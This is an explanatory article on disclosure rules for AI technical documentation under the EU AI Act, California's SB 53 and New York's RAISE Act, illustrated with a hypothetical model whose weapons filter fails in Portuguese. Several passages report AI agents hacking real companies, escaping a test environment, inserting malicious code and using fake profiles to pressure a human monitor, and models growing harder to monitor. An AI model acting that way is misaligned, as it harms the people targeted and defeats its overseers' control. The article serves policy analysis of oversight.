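# Who may read AI technical documentation: disclosure to governments alone or to independent researchers and the public

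## What the documents contain and who might read them

AI technical documentation is a developer's written record of how it built and tested an AI model or system, and of the risks it thinks remain. A model is the trained program that turns a request into text, images or actions. A system is the product built around a model, with an interface, filters and monitoring. Most of the argument over who may read the documentation concerns general-purpose AI models, the European Union AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and fit into many products. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models, though each law sets its own threshold.

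Developers publish some of this record when they release a model and keep the rest private. Some laws, including the AI Act, let public authorities demand parts that the public never sees. People disagree about whether researchers and the public should be able to read more.

Suppose a company called Norvane releases a general-purpose model named Tarn, with a filter meant to block requests for help making weapons. The filter works well in English but badly in Portuguese. Each of Norvane's documents would contain different information about this weakness.

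### The kinds of document

Training and design records describe the data, the model and the product as the developer made them. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, offer templates that divide the work among the teams that know each part. The data team records where the data came from and how it cleaned and labelled them, the model team records training settings and performance, and the application team records intended uses and limits. Each version of a record stays fixed once written, so later readers can reconstruct how things stood on a given date. Norvane's training record would show that only 2% of the filter's training examples were in Portuguese.

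Developers often keep these records confidential. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published a lengthy document about them, but the article *Behold Mythos!* listed the parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model, a rough measure of its size), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Test results can be a single score or a much fuller record. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include the method, the test questions, the scoring rules and logs of the model's outputs in a full set of results. Suppose Norvane sent Tarn 1,000 dangerous requests, 900 in English and 100 in Portuguese. The filter stopped 882 of the English requests (98%) and 68 of the Portuguese ones (68%). The overall score would be 95%, so a reader would need the results by language to see the gap.

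A risk assessment uses such results to support a judgement about danger. A safety framework, by contrast, sets out how a company plans to manage risk across its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one such framework. It commits the company to publishing risk reports that connect what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, and that explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Some developers and researchers use a stricter form of risk assessment called a safety case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context.

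Risk assessments can contain information that no test score would convey. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used its August 2026 risk report to raise its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", and to disclose an internal model it had no plans to release. In Tarn's case, Norvane might rate the risk of weapons misuse as low, on the grounds that few customers write in Portuguese and that staff monitor accounts for suspicious use. A reader could accept every number in the assessment and still disagree with that rating.

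Bengio and colleagues define incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which developing or deploying AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. An incident report from Norvane might describe a user who got past the filter forty times in Portuguese before anyone noticed. Omissions from such a report can matter a good deal. In the summer of 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had hacked real companies during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked what period and which kinds of test the review covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

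Companies that build products on someone else's model need instructions that cover the tasks the model suits, the inputs it accepts, the software it needs and the terms of its licence. EU law sets a minimum list of what the instructions must include. Norvane might advise customers who serve speakers of other languages to add their own filter, but not explain why.

The public usually gets a system card, also called a model card, which the developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. One card can cover several versions of a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different safeguards. Cards vary widely in content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them and found that more than 90% covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories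 often appeared in fewer than half. Among the leading developers, OpenAI gave the most space to safety tests in its GPT-5 documentation, while Meta's Llama 4 documentation focused on matters such as environmental footprint and fine-tuning.

Norvane could write in Tarn's system card that the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. That would be true, since the filter blocked 950 of the 1,000 requests, but it would hide the problem.

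### The possible readers

The first readers are the developer's own staff, though not every employee needs every file. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine the work people give it. The company let an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and its wider technical staff read the removed text.

The next group of readers is third-party assessors, outside organisations that examine a developer's models or documents, usually under contract. One is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what METR had seen in an earlier review of another Anthropic report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far more than the public gets. But Brundage and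 colleagues point out that the contracts behind such access rarely become public, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

Public authorities include regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, and government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike an assessor, a regulator can have the legal power to demand information. In exchange, its staff owe the developer confidentiality. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU law, describes this as a balance between the regulator's need for information and the company's need for secrecy.

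Downstream companies, which build on the model, have a narrower interest. The same chapter gives the example of a hospital that bases a chatbot on a ready-made language model. The supplier is unlikely to show the hospital the model's full configuration, but the hospital is still responsible for the data processing it controls, so it needs enough detail to meet its own duties.

A vetted researcher is an outside researcher approved, often by an authority, to see confidential material under set conditions. Vetted researchers are meant to provide independent scrutiny, which is examination by people whom neither the developer nor the authority employs or directs. An assessor on contract may be only partly independent, even if its conclusions are candid.

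The last group of readers is the public, which includes journalists and academics but also competitors and would-be attackers. Once a document is published, nobody can set conditions on how these readers use it.

### Reading documents and testing models

A reader of documents learns what the developer did and believed. A tester learns how the model behaves. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four main kinds:

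- Black-box access lets an examiner send requests to the model and study the outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets the examiner retrain it to look for dormant abilities.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test findings.

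These cannot replace one another. A black-box tester could find Tarn's weakness in an afternoon if they thought to write in Portuguese, but could not find out why the filter failed. Norvane's training record would show the likely reason, and its test results would have shown the tester where to look. Casper and colleagues say more generally that outside-the-box access lets auditors trace problems to the developer's data and methods and design better-targeted tests. They add that a model card is less informative than comprehensive records from training and testing.

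One weakness of documents is that they are the developer's account of itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system that produced them. Documents also go out of date. If Norvane retrained the filter in May, April's test results would no longer describe the current product.

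Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of the model, and the absence of public reports of such automation, supported it.

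Querying Opus 4.6 could not have revealed the miscounted answer, and reading the survey more closely could not have settled what the model was able to do. A rule that requires disclosure of the documents therefore does not by itself give anyone access to the model, and a researcher who can already use a model through a paid account still lacks the developer's records.

### Three things that can be secret

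Debates about secrecy in AI oversight often fail to distinguish between the developer's documents, an authority's findings about a model, and the rules by which the authority reviews models. Norvane's results by language are a developer's document. If a regulator tests Tarn and concludes that the filter is inadequate in Portuguese, that is a finding. If the regulator requires every filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests in each official language, that is a rule.

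Any of these can be public while the others stay closed. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people with hacking activity during a cybersecurity test. According to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), one agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. The institute could publish this finding without publishing any of Anthropic's files. Similarly, anyone can read the EU's blank *Model Documentation Form* to see what the AI Office may ask a developer for, but a developer's answers to the authorities remain confidential.

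A good reason for withholding one of these may not justify withholding another. Norvane's commercial interest in keeping its training methods secret does not justify a regulator hiding its 90% pass mark. If the pass mark were secret, outsiders who learned of the 68% figure could not tell whether Tarn had failed. A regulator does have a reason to withhold the exact test requests, since a developer who knew them could train the filter to stop those and little else. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes the same worry about a university's cheating detector, which students could evade if they knew how it worked.

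### Trade secrets, redaction and three rules of access

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Norvane's recipe for cleaning its training data could well qualify, since a competitor who read it might copy years of work cheaply. Whether the 68% figure qualifies is much less clear. Publishing it would embarrass Norvane and might drive customers away, but embarrassment alone does not meet the definition.

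Anthropic gives two reasons for redacting passages from its sabotage report. Some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without a matching public benefit. Anthropic itself weighs commercial sensitivity against public benefit, but it asks the internal and external reviewers who see the full text to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

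Three rules of access compete:

- *Authority-only access* sends the full documents to public authorities, who must keep them confidential. Supporters claim that overseers then get the detail they need while rivals and attackers get none of it.
- *Public disclosure* means publishing the documents, or a redacted version, for anyone to read. The claim is that many outside readers will catch errors that developers and authorities miss or would rather not mention.
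- *Graded access* gives different readers different parts of the documents, under different conditions. Its supporters claim that it can secure most of the benefit of outside scrutiny with much less risk of harmful leaks.

They overlap in practice. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, a developer gives the AI Office its model's parameter count to at least two significant figures, but gives national authorities and downstream companies only a range. This grades disclosure among a small group of readers that excludes the public. The EU code of practice that contains the form, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces, merely encourages developers to consider publishing the information. A more generous form of grading might let a vetted researcher see Tarn's results by language while everyone else saw only the 95%.

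## What EU law shows to authorities, researchers and the public

The EU's AI Act has a separate access rule for each document it requires. The full documents go to public authorities, usually only on request. The public gets database entries and summaries, and the Act gives independent researchers no right to read more.

### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration control. Under Article 11, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it current.

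Suppose a firm uses Norvane's model, Tarn, to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the firm's file. The firm must describe the tool's purpose and design, give reasons for the main design choices, and record where the training data came from and how staff cleaned and labelled them. It must also explain how people can oversee the tool, what risks the firm foresees, and how accurate the tool is for particular groups of people. The file must include dated test reports signed by the people responsible.

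A rejected applicant has no right to read this file. Article 18, reproduced in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the firm to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Under Article 21, the firm must give it to any authority that makes a reasoned request, and the authority must keep it confidential. Sometimes a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products, reads the file before sale, but for most Annex III uses the firm assesses its own compliance. If no authority asks for the file, people outside the firm might never read the test reports.

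Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documentation when their work requires it. Under amendments adopted in 2026, their requests go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. According to the recitals in the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. Employers who buy the hiring tool receive instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups.

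The public's main source is an EU database, which Article 71 requires the Commission to run. Before selling the hiring tool, the firm must register itself and the tool there. The entry gives the tool's purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is on sale and a copy of the declaration that it complies with the Act. It also includes the instructions for use, where a job applicant could find the tool's declared accuracy, though not the tests behind it.

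Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register in a secure section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries are shorter than the public ones and omit the instructions and any description of the data or logic. A traveller flagged by a border system therefore has less chance of finding out how it works than a job applicant has with a hiring tool. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, register with national authorities instead.

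Article 6 exempts some systems with an Annex III use from the high-risk rules if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down this assessment and still register the system, so outsiders can at least see who has claimed the exemption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

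Lawmakers kept the registration duty. The adopted text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, does not amend Article 6(4), which imposes the duty, or Articles 49 and 71, which govern registration and the database. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) nevertheless lists changes to the registration requirement. Because these articles are unchanged, any such change can affect only the annex listing the details that providers must enter.

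A&O Shearman's *AI Omnibus approaches the finish line* (2026) dates the political agreement on the package to 6 May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July. Smaller companies may now submit a simplified version of the Annex IV file, using a form the Commission will design.

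The new timetable has a larger effect on what anyone can read. It postpones the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the rules that define high-risk systems, so providers have little reason to register anything before those dates.

### General-purpose AI models

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, although providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires each provider to keep full technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, give downstream companies a smaller set of information, and publish a summary of the content used for training. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* quotes the article in full.

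Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the full file. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* has a shorter list for downstream companies. The table compares what a provider must give each reader.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish |
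| Type and origin of training data, and how staff curated them | Yes | Yes | Summary only |
| Training methods, design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No duty to publish |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | Yes | No | No duty to publish |
| Testing process and evaluation results | Yes | No | No duty to publish |

Providers must document more about models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The extra documentation must describe the provider's evaluation methods and results in detail, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

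If Tarn is in this class, Norvane's file should show that the filter stopped only 68% of dangerous requests in Portuguese. Downstream companies are less certain to learn this. Article 53 entitles them to information that gives "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and a weak filter is surely a limitation. But Annex XII does not list test results, and the duty to inform them is subject to trade secret protection. Norvane could write that the filter "may perform less well in some languages" and argue that this was enough.

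The public summary covers only the training content, so readers cannot use it to judge whether a model is safe. Providers use the AI Office's template to report the main datasets, their use of data from customers and other models, and the largest web domains from which they collected text. Most providers must list the top 10% of domains by volume, and smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A newspaper can use the list to check whether a developer copied its site.

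Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the full technical documentation or the documentation for downstream providers if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. They must still publish a summary of the content used for training. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice sends and publishes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

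The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form described earlier. Signatories keep each version of the completed form for ten years and publish contact details for the AI Office and downstream companies to request information. They normally have 14 days to answer a downstream company.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it requires signatories to give the AI Office much more. A signatory must send the office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must also send a Model Report, in which it describes the model, explains how it identified and reduced the risks, and argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. The Model Report includes any available reports from independent external evaluators. A signatory that has worked in good faith but needs more time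 can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days after release.

Signatories must send the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked, whereas the Office has to request the Article 53 file. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The publication duty is weaker. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Norvane could probably meet this standard with a page stating that Tarn has a filter that stops 95% of weapons requests.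 The AI Office could compare that page with the full report and object, but outside readers without the full report would not know if there was a reason to object.

### Article 78, clause by clause

Whatever an authority collects under these rules falls under the Act's confidentiality article, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*.

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and source code, except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. Those cases include press freedom and revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The paragraph also protects inspections and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. An authority could therefore withhold a document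 that contains no business secret if its release would interfere with an investigation.

Paragraph 2 lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies from leaks, but a historian or a court may later find that the authority no longer has the data.

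Paragraph 3 covers information that authorities share with each other in confidence. If police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use a high-risk system and disclosure would endanger security, nobody may disclose the information without first consulting the authority that supplied it and the authority using the system. When such authorities develop their own systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it.

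Paragraph 4 leaves duties under criminal law intact and still allows authorities to exchange information with each other and issue warnings. A regulator that discovered Tarn's weakness could therefore warn people about it without publishing Norvane's file. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection.

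The Maltese lawyer Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this arrangement favours companies. Gauci writes that a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality, while the authority has to show that its request is strictly necessary, a term the Act does not define. The relevant article of the Act also has no procedure for settling such disputes. A provider could redact its documents or refuse to hand them over, and the authority would have to litigate before it could read them.

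This criticism rests partly on a clause Gauci quotes, under which confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement, but Article 78 as adopted contains no such clause. Gauci also treats "strictly necessary" as a test for disclosure, when it limits what authorities may ask for. A company can still use that limit to argue that a request goes too far.

Article 78 is better read as governing how authorities treat documents they have received, without giving companies a right to withhold them. Article 53 expressly makes documentation obtained under it, "including trade secrets", subject to Article 78, which would make little sense if providers could withhold those secrets. A provider of a general-purpose model that refuses a formal request for documents risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gauci's point about the missing procedure was stronger,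 at least in July 2025, but the Commission has since adopted a procedure for general-purpose models.

### How the Commission can examine a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

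Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each secrecy claim, document by document, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of every removed passage. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also reject a claim or find that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must then give the company a week to object, and if the company does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision to disclose. This procedure addresses much of Gauci's complaint about bare assertions and partly meets proposals for authorities or courts to rule on secrecy claims. But it is for cases that may lead to fines, and the Commission can choose whether to use it. The regulation provides no equivalent for national authorities that supervise high-risk systems.

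Article 2 covers access to the model itself. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. That would matter in Tarn's case, because a company that saw a sudden run of Portuguese requests could guess what the Commission was testing.

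The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object to an expert in writing. Article 78 requires experts to protect what they see, and the regulation gives them no right to publish it. The experts are independent of the developer, but their scrutiny is not fully independent because they work on the Commission's behalf.

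Only the company under investigation has a right of "access to the file", and only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. The company then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts acting for the company can see the rest of the evidence unredacted, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. They may use it only for the case and related proceedings. They must sign terms of disclosure and tell the Commission if they join the company or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the following three years.

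These terms are a form of graded access. They show that the Commission will let outsiders read highly sensitive material under enforceable conditions, but it offers this only to the advisers of a company defending itself, and university researchers cannot apply.

### The first requests

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and for reports from whistleblowers and downstream companies, so people without access to the documents can still alert it to possible problems.

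More than thirty providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not published training summaries or had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks with the office.

The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Besides the three Anthropic cases described earlier, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This supports giving an authority legal powers, since the public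 had only what the companies chose to release.

According to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The public therefore knows roughly what the Commission asked, but Article 78 protects the confidential parts of the answers.

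Those answers may not be enough on their own. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell among its supporters. The letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

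In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the hacking incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026). On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

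### A researcher asks for the test results

A researcher in Lisbon suspects that Tarn's filter is weak in Portuguese and wants Norvane's results by language. The AI Act gives her no way to ask for them, but she can ask under an older law, Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions, including documents that companies have sent them. She does not have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, or 30 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, she can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

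Her request may fail immediately because the Commission does not have the results. The regulation covers only documents in an institution's possession, and Norvane need not supply its Article 53 file until an authority asks. She has a better chance if Norvane signed the Code of Practice, since the AI Office should then hold Tarn's Model Report. (The file on the hiring tool would be with a national authority, if anywhere, so she would need to use national law to ask for it.)

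If the Commission does hold the results, it will probably refuse to release them on grounds of public security. Tarn's tests concern weapons, and an attacker would see from the figures that they should write in Portuguese. This exception is absolute, so once the Commission shows that disclosure would undermine public security, no public interest in safety research can outweigh that harm.

Suppose she asks instead for tests of whether Tarn treats job applicants unfairly. Security is no longer a reason to refuse, but the Commission can still withhold the tests to protect Norvane's commercial interests or an investigation. In competition cases, the EU courts let the Commission presume that releasing documents from an investigation file would do harm, without examining each one. They have reasoned that a public right to the file would undermine rules that deliberately give access only to the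 parties. The 2026 implementing regulation contains similar restrictions, so a court might well extend the presumption to an AI Act case. If no investigation is under way, the Commission should examine the specific document and release any part that no exception covers.

She could still argue that an overriding public interest requires disclosure, but the closest precedent is discouraging. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, tested technology for screening travellers, including software meant to detect lies from their faces. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for documents on the project's approval and progress. The agency released some and withheld others, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

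Breyer won part of the case in the General Court (*Breyer v REA*, T-158/19) in December 2021. The court found that the agency had failed to deal with the request for the approval documents, and that it had withheld material that was not commercially sensitive, including material on ethics and law. But the court let the agency withhold information about the technology. It accepted that the public has an interest in debating such systems, and held that the participants' duty to publish their results would serve that interest well enough. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal (C-135/22 P) in September 2023.

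The precedent only partly fits the Lisbon researcher's case. Breyer's claim to see the documents was stronger because public money paid for iBorderCtrl, whereas Norvane funded Tarn with its own money. On the other hand, the courts relied on a duty to publish results, and Norvane has no comparable duty beyond the high-level summary in the Code. The researcher could argue that if Norvane withholds its results, the public will get much less than the iBorderCtrl participants had to publish. This argument is reasonable, but the courts have not yet ruled on it.

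She would do best to ask for the parts least connected to Norvane's technology, such as the Commission's general correspondence about test methods or its legal analysis, though exceptions can cover these too. Even a successful lawsuit might come too late to be useful. Breyer waited almost five years from the first request to the final judgment, and Norvane would probably replace Tarn several times in that much time.

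## What California, New York and China publish and what they keep confidential

Under EU law, developers send their most complete documents to authorities and publish little. California and New York require the largest developers to publish more about safety but collect much less confidential information. China requires companies to file detailed documents with a regulator, which publishes little more than the name of each service.

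### What developers must publish in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the act "very light-touch".

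AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text of the act. The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which it calls frontier models. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose Tarn and Norvane meet both tests.

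Norvane must first publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

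The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten matters. Norvane could set its danger thresholds high, as long as it described them. But it must follow whatever it publishes and can face a penalty of up to $1 million if it does not. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Norvane must then publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

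Norvane would have to list Portuguese as a supported language in Tarn's report. It could summarise the weapons tests by writing that the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, because SB 53 does not require results by language. However, the act forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General could argue that the 95% figure misled readers, given that Norvane knew the figure for Portuguese was 68%, but would first have to learn of the Portuguese result.

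Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They decide what to remove, and no official checks the redactions before publication. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing what they removed, and must keep the unredacted original for five years. For example, Norvane might write that it had removed "details of filter performance, to protect public safety".

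This duty is limited because it applies to passages that a developer cuts from a published document, and SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments. If Norvane writes a short summary that never mentions languages, it has no redaction to justify.

### What California receives in confidence

Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives only incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments. The law does not require developers to send a full assessment to any authority.

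The summaries cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. Large developers send one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. If Norvane kept a more capable version of Tarn for its own engineers, the confidential summary would be the only account of it that SB 53 required, and the public might learn nothing specific about it.

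Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

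Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 would not meet that part of the definition unless someone was hurt. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to report it only if another part applied, for example if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit is exempt.

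SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which normally gives anyone a right to request state documents. The legislature explained that these reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption applies to the whole document, so the office does not have to release the harmless parts. A request for Norvane's quarterly summary would fail even if it contained no trade secrets or dangerous details.

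The office or the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. Inside the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read those summaries.

From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the law covers few companies and few events qualify, the report may give little more than the number of incidents, without identifying the models involved. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

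California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can also get documents by investigating. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over that summer's hacking incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, they show a drawback of collecting so little in advance, because the state had to start requesting the records after the harm and still lacked them months later.

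Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also give information to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Developers must not retaliate if the employee reasonably believes the information reveals a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. So an engineer who worked on Tarn's filter might report the Portuguese results, but this protection would not cover giving them to a newspaper.

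### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the act with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

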